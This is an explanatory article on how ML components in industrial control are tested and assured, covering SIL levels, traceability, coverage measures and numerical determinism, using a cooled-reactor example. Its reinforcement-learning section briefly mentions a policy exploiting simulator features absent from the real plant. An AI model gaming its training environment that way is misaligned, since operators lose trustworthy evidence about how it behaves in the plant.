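# Testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI components in safety-critical industrial control systems

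## Industrial control, safety functions and the terms of testing

Testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) produce evidence that a system is fit for use. In industrial control, engineers now have to apply them to machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. These components may estimate a temperature where no sensor survives, forecast a pump failure, or set a valve's position. A wrong output in a chemical plant, power station or water works can spoil a batch, stop production or injure people. The long-established methods for assuring ordinary control equipment and software depend on a written specification and a design that people can read and check. A trained model has much less of both, so its assurance has become a separate subject.

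### The layers of plant control

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a liquid. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the plant should hold, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, applies the correction, which changes the temperature, and the sensor measures again. This is a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the actuator follows fixed settings, and in manual mode, a person controls the process. NIST is now revising the guide, following its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

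According to IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?*, a temperature sensor changes its electrical resistance or generates a small voltage, and a transmitter filters out noise and scales the result to a standard signal. The controller receives this signal rather than the temperature itself. An ML component on the same wiring works from the same signal and inherits any calibration fault.

A common local controller is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs an engineer's program and updates its outputs. The program often includes proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Three numbers weight these terms, and an engineer can read and adjust each one.

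Supervisory systems sit above the local controllers. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the controllers of one site, such as a refinery. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does similar work for equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a water network. Both collect measurements and send set points to the local controllers. Control loops can be nested, with one loop supplying the set point of another. NIST gives loop cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Operators follow the process on screens, change set points and respond to alarms. A database called a historian stores the measurements, and years of these records are a natural source of training data for an ML component.

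Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system that takes no part in normal running. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the control system so that a control failure could not disable it. Some newer products let the two communicate, though the safety part must still comply with IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. Keeping the systems separate allows a plant to use a trained model for normal control without making that model the last defence against an accident, provided that the two systems do not share a sensor, valve or power supply whose failure would disable both.

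### Delay, downtime and physical harm

In a plant, a chemical reaction continues while the control computer restarts, so late responses and hangs are more serious than in office computing. NIST describes OT as generally time-critical and says that, although the volume of data may be modest, long delays or delays that vary from one cycle to the next are unacceptable. A correct cooling command is useless if it arrives after the temperature has run away, so an ML component's slowest response matters more than its average speed.

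Many processes run continuously, and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, so NIST considers exhaustive testing before deployment essential to high availability. Equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for typical office systems. Both the vendor and the user need to test a software update, which may also require fresh validation. ML developers are used to quickly retraining and redeploying a model that performs badly, but in a plant somebody has to assess every retrained version as a change. Over a decade, feedstocks also change, catalysts age and pipes foul. Such changes in the plant or its data can make a trained model less accurate even if nobody modifies it, an effect known as drift.

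Because failures in OT can cause physical harm, the priorities in OT are human safety first and protection of the process second, whereas in office IT the confidentiality and integrity of data come first. Damage can also appear far from the fault, so testing one component in isolation reveals little about how a failure might spread. In one example from NIST, the microwave link of a power grid's SCADA system fails, a large generating unit goes offline for lack of monitoring, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts that affect refineries and water treatment works.

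### Functional safety and its four levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standards in this field, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Its *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* uses the example of an electric motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat does not, because it protects against the same hazard without responding to an input.

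A safety function is an action that brings a plant to, or keeps it in, a safe state when a specific hazard arises. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do. In IEC's example, it must open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The risk assessment determines how reliably the function must do this, which engineers express as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve.

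The standard defines the levels on two scales. For safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, which it calls low-demand mode, the measure is the average probability that the function fails on demand, meaning on an occasion when it has to act. For functions that work continuously to keep the process safe, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
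|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. If an accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection, a function with a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. One IEC slide places a factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band, but it is SIL 1 according to IEC's own table. A dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper edge of SIL 2, means one dangerous failure in about 114 years of operation.

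High-demand mode falls between the two modes. In it, a function acts only on demand but more than once a year. For this mode, IEC 61511 permits either scale and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, show how the choice matters, using the example of a flare system, which burns off gas from equipment that has to lose pressure. The gas collects in a drum whose outlet must open at a set pressure. A safety function made of one pressure transmitter, one logic unit and one valve opens the outlet. If that function fails, a mechanical element opens at a slightly higher pressure.

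The frequency of the accident is the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability that the safety function fails and the probability that the mechanical element fails too. The tolerable frequency in the example is once in 10,000 years, and the published results correspond to a mechanical element that fails once in 100 demands. The safety function's probability of failure on each demand can therefore be at most 0.01 divided by the number of demands per year. At two demands a year the limit is 0.005, which is SIL 2, while at twenty it is 0.0005, which is SIL 3, even though the drum, the gas and the hazard are the same. The safety function must therefore be more reliable if anything makes demands more frequent, including a controller that doesn't hold the pressure steady.

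The calculation also depends on how often the devices are proof-tested, because a valve can seize months before anyone notices. In the simple formula for a chain of single devices, the probability of failure on demand is roughly the combined rate of undetected dangerous failures times half the interval between tests. The three devices in the example have a combined rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. To keep the probability at 0.005, the operator must test them every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year. Reaching 0.0005 would require a test every 244 hours, and Lundteigen and colleagues point out that very frequent testing wears the devices out. On the hourly scale, the same failure rate puts the hardware in the SIL 1 band, and the formula does not include the proof-test interval. Interpreting a SIL figure therefore requires knowing which scale it refers to and, on the demand scale,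 how often the equipment is tested.

These calculations cover random hardware failures, which come from wear and degradation. IEC separates them from systematic failures, which people introduce through a wrong specification, a software error or a bad modification. It describes systematic failures as the reason the SIL concept exists. It also summarises a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, and design and implementation in 15%. A trained model's errors are systematic, because its parameters do not wear out and whether it fails depends on the inputs it receives from the plant.

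### Machine learning in brief

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that pair an input with a known correct output, such as an hour of sensor readings with the laboratory's measurement of the product at the end of that hour. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the "loss", a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. The most prominent type of model for this is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and no individual weight has a meaning that an engineer could check in the way they check a PID setting.

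A model can reproduce its training examples and still fail on new ones, so developers hold some data out of training and measure the model's error on it. In plant records, two readings taken a second apart are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the held-out set and makes the measured error too low. Holding out whole weeks or production campaigns gives a more accurate estimate.

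Even a properly measured held-out result applies only to conditions like those in the data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that this coverage is hard even to define when there are many sensors. Engineers therefore define an operating envelope, the range of plant conditions for which they have specified and tested the component. The edges of this envelope tend to be poorly documented. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a feasibility study on ethylene oxide production, identifies the shortage of real failure data as one of the major challenges in chemical process safety. Plant data historians hold years of records from normal operation but usually very few from emergencies.

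In reinforcement learning, an algorithm is not given the correct answers but tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that maps the observed state of the plant to an action. For a cooling system, the reward might fall with every degree of deviation from the set point and every litre of water used. Because trial and error on a live reactor is unacceptable, much of the training has to happen in a simulator, and the policy can then exploit features of the simulator that the plant lacks.

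Large language models are neural networks trained first to predict the next word in enormous collections of text and then to perform particular tasks. Their output usually includes some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. An AI agent is software that uses these or other models to start actions by itself. Both are moving closer to use with plant equipment. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) deals with plain-language interfaces to industrial controllers, where the safety of a command depends on the state of the plant. For example, "open the drain valve" is harmless when a vessel is empty and cold, but dangerous when it is full and under pressure.

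### From monitoring to direct control

In joint guidance from December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, group established and potential uses of AI by plant layer. They place predictive models mainly in the operational layers and language models in the business networks above them. Most of the examples involve monitoring, such as searching SCADA or DCS data for early signs of faulty equipment or using historian data to forecast when a machine will need maintenance. The agencies' fictional case is a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they give for a wrong prediction is replacing a part too early.

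One step closer to the process, a model recommends an action and an operator decides whether to take it. Set-point optimisation is closer still. The model chooses the targets, such as the furnace temperature that uses least fuel, while conventional control loops hold the plant to them and fixed limits restrict the targets the model can set. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, list optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert their supervisors as one kind of AI system that infrastructure operators may use. In direct control, the model's output goes straight to the actuator. The agencies give modest examples for local controllers, where some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state.

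The evidence needed for assurance depends on whether an AI component gives advice, controls the plant or performs a safety function. Advice affects the plant through a person, so testing has to cover the model's accuracy and also whether operators catch bad recommendations and whether false alarms reduce their attention. The protection an operator provides also depends on the time available, and if an operator has two seconds to accept or refuse a recommendation, the model is effectively controlling the plant.

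When an AI component controls a plant, its outputs change its future inputs. A half-degree error that looks trivial on held-out data can accumulate over an hour of closed-loop running or make the temperature oscillate. The evidence has to cover how the model and plant behave together over time, whether outputs arrive on time, and how many extra demands the arrangement places on the safety system.

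A safety function has a numerical target but acts rarely, so ordinary operation yields little evidence of whether it meets that target. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect AI to be used in safety instrumented functions only in rare cases. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover the extra steps it would need, such as data preparation, training and drift monitoring. CISA and ASD's ACSC go further on language models, advising that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

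### A cooled reactor

One example can illustrate the different kinds of evidence. A vessel in a chemical plant receives a steady feed of raw material, and the reaction inside gives off heat. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the vessel. With too little cooling, the contents warm up and the reaction speeds up, giving off heat even faster. Past a certain point this becomes a thermal runaway, which can burst the vessel. Too much cooling causes a less dramatic problem, because the reaction slows and unreacted material builds up.

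In every control cycle, a neural network sets the flow of cooling water based on the temperatures in the vessel and the jacket, the feed rate and the temperature of the incoming water. A conventional controller serves as the fallback and can take over the cooling valve. An independent high-temperature trip, with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve, stops the feed when the vessel gets too hot. Material already inside keeps reacting for a while, so the trip temperature has to leave a margin.

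The trip is a safety function rated SIL 2 in low-demand mode, so its probability of failure on demand lies between 0.001 and 0.01. The network is part of normal control and has no SIL, and the trip's rating does not cover it. Even with the trip in place, the network must perform well enough that the trip is needed no more than once a year, the limit for low-demand mode.

### Four words for gathering evidence

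NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a future standard, distinguishes the four terms in TEVV, which people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is the broadest term and means any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of several methods of evaluation.

For the reactor, evaluation is the overall judgement of whether the network should replace the existing cooling controller, based on temperature records, energy use, interviews with operators and any other relevant evidence. Testing is narrower and follows a fixed, repeatable procedure that produces a measurement. Here, engineers feed the network 500 recorded temperature histories and count how often its chosen flow differs from the required flow by more than 2%.

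Verification checks the network against its written specification. For example, engineers can use testing, mathematical proof or inspection of a limiter on the output to check that the flow never drops below a specified minimum while the feed is open. Validation checks whether the network does what its users need in the real plant, and a network can fail validation after passing verification. If the specification was written for cooling water at 15 °C and the river reaches 24 °C in August, a network that meets every written requirement may still be unable to hold the required temperature. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the site and its operators, which the model's developer may not have.

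Machine-learning usage makes the vocabulary more confusing. Developers commonly divide their records into training data, "validation data" for choosing between versions of a model, and "test data" for the final measurement. A good score on validation data does not validate the model in the engineering sense, because nobody has yet checked whether the model meets the plant's needs. The definitions are also still open to revision. NIST again invited comments on what the four terms should mean when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

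## What software assurance asks for and what a trained model can supply

Testing alone cannot establish that safety software is correct, because even a small program has more possible inputs than anyone can try. Engineers therefore also control how they develop the software. They start from written requirements, link each requirement to the code that implements it, review the design, analyse the code without running it, test the parts and then the whole, and repeat the relevant steps after every change. Engineers can apply some version of every step to a neural network, but most of these versions provide weaker evidence.

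| Activity | Conventional software | Nearest equivalent for a neural network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Requirements precise enough to code from | Plant-level requirements plus training data | The right output for inputs between and beyond the examples |
| Traceability | Links between each requirement and its code | Links from requirements to groups of training records | The part of the model that meets a given requirement |
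| Design review | Engineers read the structure and logic | Engineers review the data, network layout and training settings | Review of the rule that the model learned |
| Static analysis | Tools search the code for errors without running it | The same tools on the code that runs the network, and proofs about the weights where feasible | Most of the connection between clean code and correct behaviour |
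| Unit tests with structural coverage | Tests of each function and a measure of the code they exercise | Tests of the whole network and a measure of the neurons they activate | Separately testable parts and a meaningful stopping point |
| Integration tests | Tests with the real hardware and plant | The same tests | Help from unit tests in locating a fault |
| Change control | Repeat tests of the parts that a change affects | Repeat tests of the whole model after retraining | A short, readable list of changes |

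### From a requirement to a line of code

The aviation software standard DO-178C lays out this chain in detail, and *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) looks for counterparts to its parts in a neural network. Under the standard, high-level requirements state what the software must do. Engineers divide the function into components and refine the requirements into low-level ones, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. Checking traces in both directions helps engineers find requirements that have no code, perhaps because somebody forgot to implement them, and code that has no requirement and may do something nobody wanted.

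Suppose the cooled reactor had a conventional controller that was required to open the cooling valve to at least 80% when the vessel is above 150 °C and warming by more than 0.5 °C a minute. A programmer can write that requirement as one conditional statement. A reviewer can see whether someone typed 15 instead of 150, and a tester can try 149.9 °C and 150.1 °C. If the site later lowers the limit to 145 °C, engineers can trace the requirement to the statement and its tests.

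A small network for the same job might have four inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output, giving it 2,851 adjustable numbers. None of them is the 150 °C limit, and many of them affect the valve position at any given temperature. The code that runs the network is short and ordinary. Static analysis can confirm that it never reads outside its memory, but the result would be the same if the adjustable numbers were random. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) finds that the DO-178 process breaks down here because engineers cannot simply carry requirements down to explicit lines of code.

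Aravantinos and Diehl argue that better tools would not close this gap. If engineers could break the task into low-level requirements, they could program the parts by hand and would have little reason to train a network. This argument comes mainly from computer vision and is weaker for the reactor, where a conventional controller already exists as the fallback. The reactor's engineers can write many requirements for the network, such as a minimum flow and a maximum speed for the valve, but they cannot identify the weights that implement any of them.

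### Training data as a partial specification

Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing low-level requirements with the training data, the network's layout and what they call the learning configuration. The learning configuration includes the loss function, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware used for training. Together, the three replacements contain everything the training software needs to produce the weights, just as low-level requirements contain everything a programmer needs to write the code.

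The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples that is always incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get a response between their responses. This is reasonable for the reactor in steady operation. If the valve should be 40% open at 140 °C and 50% open at 144 °C, 45% is a sensible setting for 142 °C. Close to a thermal runaway, however, the heat output climbs steeply and the right setting may change abruptly. Beyond the hottest recorded temperature, the model has no second example to interpolate towards.

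Checking the training data cannot replace checking the trained network, because even faultless data do not guarantee safe behaviour. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied a network that suggests movements for a car on a motorway and must never suggest a fast move to the left when another vehicle is there. They checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre, then trained networks of several sizes on the same data and calculated the highest leftward speed that each could suggest in that situation. Where the calculation finished, these speeds ranged from about 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and some of the networks failed to guarantee the safety property.

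Engineers can still make the data easier to audit. Linking a whole dataset to one broad requirement does not justify any particular record, so Aravantinos and Diehl suggest an intermediate document that divides the operating conditions into parts and links each record to one of them. For the reactor, three ranges of feed rate, four ranges of water temperature and three phases (start-up, steady running and shutdown) would give 36 combinations. Engineers could then see, before training a model, that a combination such as start-up at a high feed rate with warm river water has no records.

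Some combinations will have almost no data because they are dangerous or rare. For nuclear power, *Machine learning in safety critical industry domains* (Linnosmaa, Tikka and colleagues, 2020) suggests filling such gaps with detailed simulations. The simulator then supplies part of the network's specification, including any errors in the simulated physics.

### Why activating every neuron proves little

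In ordinary software, structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. A strict form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, so a statement that no test executes indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

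Cheng and colleagues show that MC/DC transfers poorly to neural networks. If every unit applies a smooth function such as the arctangent, the network has no branches and a single test satisfies MC/DC. Many networks instead use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which contains a branch because it outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable for these networks because the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Strictly, MC/DC requires only that each branch go both ways, which a modest set of inputs may achieve, but covering all the combinations would take too long. The reactor network's 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns. With only four inputs, geometry rules out most of them, but the upper limit is still about 63 billion, and each pattern has its own linear formula.

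Researchers have therefore devised measures specifically for networks. The earliest, neuron coverage, is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. High coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%. Neuron coverage is also insensitive to gross errors. Reversing the sign of every weight leading to the reactor network's output would make the valve close when it should open, but coverage would not change because all 100 units would respond as before. Tests with known correct answers would catch an error this large. Coverage is supposed to show that those tests have missed nothing important, but it cannot show this when a unit that is active at 140 °C takes part in a different calculation at 160 °C.

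Experiments support this doubt. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the detection of defects, while 33 showed a negative one. A measure modelled on MC/DC did no better in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Across 200 test sets for one image network, it had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to make a model err. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also found coverage a poor indicator of fault detection.

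Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by adversarial inputs alone. Breadth and fault detection are different qualities, because a test set made up entirely of extreme cases may expose many faults while leaving normal operation untested. This objection weakens the case against coverage, but their results also show a problem with a leading coverage measure, which is based on the spread (variance) of neuron outputs. Adding tests can lower the score. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers had responded by counting only tests that raise the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below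 the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot know when to stop.

Most of this evidence comes from images. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), 64 studies used a standard set of handwritten digits, whereas tabular data, the closest category to plant sensor readings, received little attention. The field has not settled on one measure. The software tool *ADEPT* (2026) combines several families of measures, including mutation scores, which measure how many deliberately introduced faults a test set detects. For the reactor, engineers could train a network on deliberately mislabelled temperatures and check whether their 500 test histories reveal the fault.

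### Reviews, integration and change

A design review of a network covers the process that produced it more than the result. Aravantinos and Diehl note that developers arrive at a network by trial and error, and that its history of changes is often the only explanation for its final form. Reviewers therefore need a record of which versions the developers abandoned and why, more than they would in a conventional project.

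Integration testing is affected least. Engineers can connect the network to the real controller and check temperatures and response times as they would for any other controller. But the cause of a failed test is harder to find. Unit tests of conventional software narrow the search to one component, whereas Aravantinos and Diehl conclude that a network cannot have low-level tests because it has no low-level requirements to test against. That leaves tests of the whole model, and nobody expects a 100% pass rate. The reactor's engineers must decide in advance how many wrong valve settings they will accept and how large each error may be.

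Changes are harder to contain. If the network undercools the vessel whenever the river is warm, the team can add warm-water records and retrain it. Retraining may alter all 2,851 numbers, including those that produced the right behaviour in winter. An engineer can learn almost nothing by comparing the old and new weights, so the team has to repeat all the tests. It also has to keep the data, layout and learning configuration behind each version, because people easily lose track of which dataset produced which network. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, parameters or configuration can have very large effects, and call for new methods of managing such changes.

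### How research compared with IEC 61508

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the main functional safety standard, lists properties that safety software should have. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, examined how far research on neural networks addressed them. They searched six digital libraries and found 950 papers after removing duplicates. Screening reduced these to 27, and following up references added 56, for a total of 83 papers from 2011 to 2018. They checked the papers against nine properties, such as correctness, completeness and fault tolerance, across four phases: architecture design, software module testing, integration with the hardware, and software verification.

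The largest group, 31 papers, tried to make networks easier to interpret. But Zhang and Li judged that explaining individual outputs does little for safety assurance, and found that work on a network's overall logic was rare and mostly limited to small or specific models. Only three papers addressed repeatability, which Zhang and Li use to mean that repeated testing gives consistent results. All three concerned module testing and dealt with generating tests automatically. Checking whether a network itself gives the same output for the same input is a separate task that requires measurements on the actual hardware.

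No paper covered defence against common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts meant to back each other up. For example, a plant might run three networks and use the majority output. If all three read the same faulty temperature sensor, they can output the same wrong valve position, and the redundancy gives no protection.

The review is now dated, and its coverage of process plants was always incomplete. Of the 83 papers, 59 concerned safety-critical systems in general, and the rest covered cars, aircraft, robots and one healthcare application. The search terms included cars, aircraft and smart grids but were otherwise broad phrases such as "cyber-physical system", so the review could easily have missed work on chemical reactors.

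A later review, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), covered 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, with an emphasis on transport. Research had grown, but specialists in robustness, uncertainty, explanation and verification still worked largely apart, on a narrow range of datasets and models. No method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software. The review excluded hardware faults, so it gives little indication of whether the gap on common-cause failure had closed. In 2025, the National Academies still found little research or established practice for evaluating ML systems during integration, deployment and operation.

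### Is AI testing a branch of software testing?

Zhang and Li concluded that the main testing and verification activities in IEC 61508-3 remain valid for neural networks, although most need new techniques. Spring and Bawa (2024) go further in *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, arguing that AI systems are software, so TEVV for AI must be part of software TEVV, which has more than four decades of experience behind it. They accept that tools and technical details differ, but see no difference large enough to justify a drastically different approach. They add that a separate process would take organisations time and money.

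Conventional software can also be deadly. In the 1980s, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order, often unpredictably. Such faults can be hard to reproduce and locate even when engineers can read the code. Still, a trained model may need different evidence of safety. Once engineers understand a race condition, they can change the code to enforce the right order, but they have no equivalent repair for a wrong response that depends on thousands of weights.

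Spring and Bawa argue that all safety-critical software needs testing for validity and reliability. Their example is automatic braking, whose designers must allow for slippery roads, unexpected pedestrians and a suitable safety margin. The reactor's engineers must likewise allow for warm cooling water and fouled pipes, whatever type of controller they use. The type of controller does affect what a successful test implies about untested conditions. An engineer can read a conventional program's code to see whether a different rule applies at the next temperature, but with the network must rely on the smoothness assumption or a separate proof.

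The last step, the claim that all software is fundamentally probabilistic, combines three separate ideas. The first is sensitivity to small changes. Through a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, an attacker could gain total control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of input. This is a good argument because it shows that abrupt failures are not unique to neural networks. The second is randomness, which ordinary programs also use, for instance in cryptography. But this describes the reactor's network poorly. Zhang and Li point out that a network whose weights stay fixed after training behaves deterministically, at least in principle. The third is statistical error, which applies to the network in the sense that engineers estimate how often its errors occur across many inputs.

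The remaining idea is Rice's theorem, which Spring and Bawa summarise as meaning that non-trivial properties of programs in general cannot be proved ahead of time. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether its output ever exceeds a limit. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. This holds even for programs that behave identically on every run, so it does not depend on probability. Engineers may still be able to prove the property for a particular program.

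The theorem is even less of an obstacle for the reactor's network on its own. It applies to programming languages that can express any computation, including computations that never finish, whereas this network performs a fixed number of simple operations and stops. Cheng and colleagues proved that their largest network's suggested leftward speed could never exceed 3 metres per second when a vehicle was on the left. The proof took about three hours. Their method ran out of time when they tried to find the exact maximum for the same network, so the practical constraint was computing time. Someone also had to choose the limit of 3 metres per second, because a proof can't establish that it is the right one.

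### The case for a new discipline

The National Academies conclude that using ML components safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline, which is nearly the opposite of Spring and Bawa's conclusion. They identify ten research gaps, from tools for specifying data to measures of safety in particular operating conditions. They base this on how ML components fail. Training usually minimises the average error, which sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. A detector for unfamiliar inputs can also fail, because developers can test it only on examples of novelty that they thought of. Some of the assumptions behind a component's validity therefore cannot be checked before deployment. In 2022, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) took a similar position in *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, which describes AI software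 as too complex for detailed requirements and rates current verification and validation techniques below traditional ones.

Many of the National Academies' examples involve cameras on public roads, where nobody can write down what a car looks like in every possible image. The reactor is easier to specify because its four inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, and engineers can state most of the hazardous combinations. Rare situations are still just as much of a problem, however. If one training record in 10,000 comes from the start of a runaway, a network can respond badly to all such records and still have a very low average error.

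The two sides differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. The National Academies keep the V-model, a standard plan that pairs each design stage with a later testing stage, but change the work done at each stage. Engineers would list operating scenarios, set an accuracy target and a data requirement for each, and give a separate verification team its own data. Spring and Bawa could accept these changes as adaptations of the existing process. Their position is good advice on organising the work, since a plant gains nothing from a separate AI process that ignores hazard analysis or change control. It is weaker as a claim about evidence, because an activity can keep its name while its results support a much narrower conclusion.

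Several of the differences are of degree. Ordinary software also has incomplete requirements, too many inputs to test and abrupt failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that conventional code coverage, too, may correlate poorly with detecting defects. Ordinary software can also contain numbers that no individual requirement explains, such as the entries in a large lookup table fitted to plant measurements. However, each entry affects only a small range of conditions, so an engineer can inspect or correct that range alone.

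A neural network differs in kind from conventional software because it offers no such separation. Traces, unit tests and limited retesting all depend on assigning a behaviour to a part of the program. In conventional software, a failed test reveals a mistake that somebody should find and remove. But a network that errs on three of 500 temperature histories may be the normal result of competent training, and retraining it to correct those three may introduce errors elsewhere. The engineers then have to show that the valve limits, the fallback controller and the high-temperature trip can handle the remaining errors.

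## Measurements of repeatability and timing

Engineers learn more from a failed test if they can run it again and get the same failure. If the reactor's network errs on the same three of 500 temperature histories in every run, the team can study those histories and check whether a repair works. If the three change from run to run, the team cannot tell whether a repair worked or the network passed by chance. People call a component with repeatable results "deterministic", but they also use the word for three other properties, and a neural network can have one of these properties without the others.

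### Four meanings of "deterministic"

Repeatability can mean that the same input always gives the same output. For networks that carry values over from one control cycle to the next, the internal state has to match too. A network with frozen weights meets this condition in principle, but on a real computer the result also depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers.

"Deterministic" can also mean that an answer always arrives within a fixed time. An ordinary layered network performs the same number of operations for every input, which makes its timing easier to predict, but it may still be delayed when the computer interrupts it or waits for memory. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats stable output and reliable timing as independent properties and proposes measuring both before a device reaches the market. A plant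 controller also needs both, so repeatability here means the same output within the same time limit.

Some engineers use the word to mean that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Freezing the weights does not ensure this. A network could move the cooling valve from 40% to 80% open when the temperature rises by 0.1 °C, and do so every time it receives the same inputs. Ruling out such jumps requires a mathematical bound on how much the output can change for a small change in input, or at least tests of neighbouring inputs.

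The remaining meaning is that behaviour does not change through learning in service. A frozen network meets this condition by definition, but networks in a plant need not be frozen. Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*, trained small models on a PLC itself and argue that this would allow rapid retraining when operating conditions shift. After such retraining, the model in service may differ from the one that engineers tested.

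### Where variation comes from

Much of the randomness in machine learning occurs during training. The algorithm usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce two different networks. This source of variation ends when the team freezes and saves one set of weights.

Rounding can also make a network's output vary for the same input. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a network estimates the hottest temperature in a vessel where no sensor survives, and the control program stops the feed when the estimate reaches 150 °C. The network's last step adds 149, 0.4 and 0.4 on a computer that keeps three significant digits. Working from left to right, the computer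 rounds 149.4 to 149, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 149 again, so the feed continues. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 149 + 0.8 is 149.8, which rounds to 150, so the program stops the feed.

Real computers usually keep more digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 150 are about 0.000015 apart, so the order of additions changes the decision only when the estimate is extremely close to the limit. Sensor noise would change the estimate much more than rounding does. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, neighbouring numbers near 150 are a whole degree apart, and the sum is the same as in the three-digit example. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that using 32 bits for the sensitive parts of a calculation can reduce the differences between runs but is not guaranteed to eliminate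 them.

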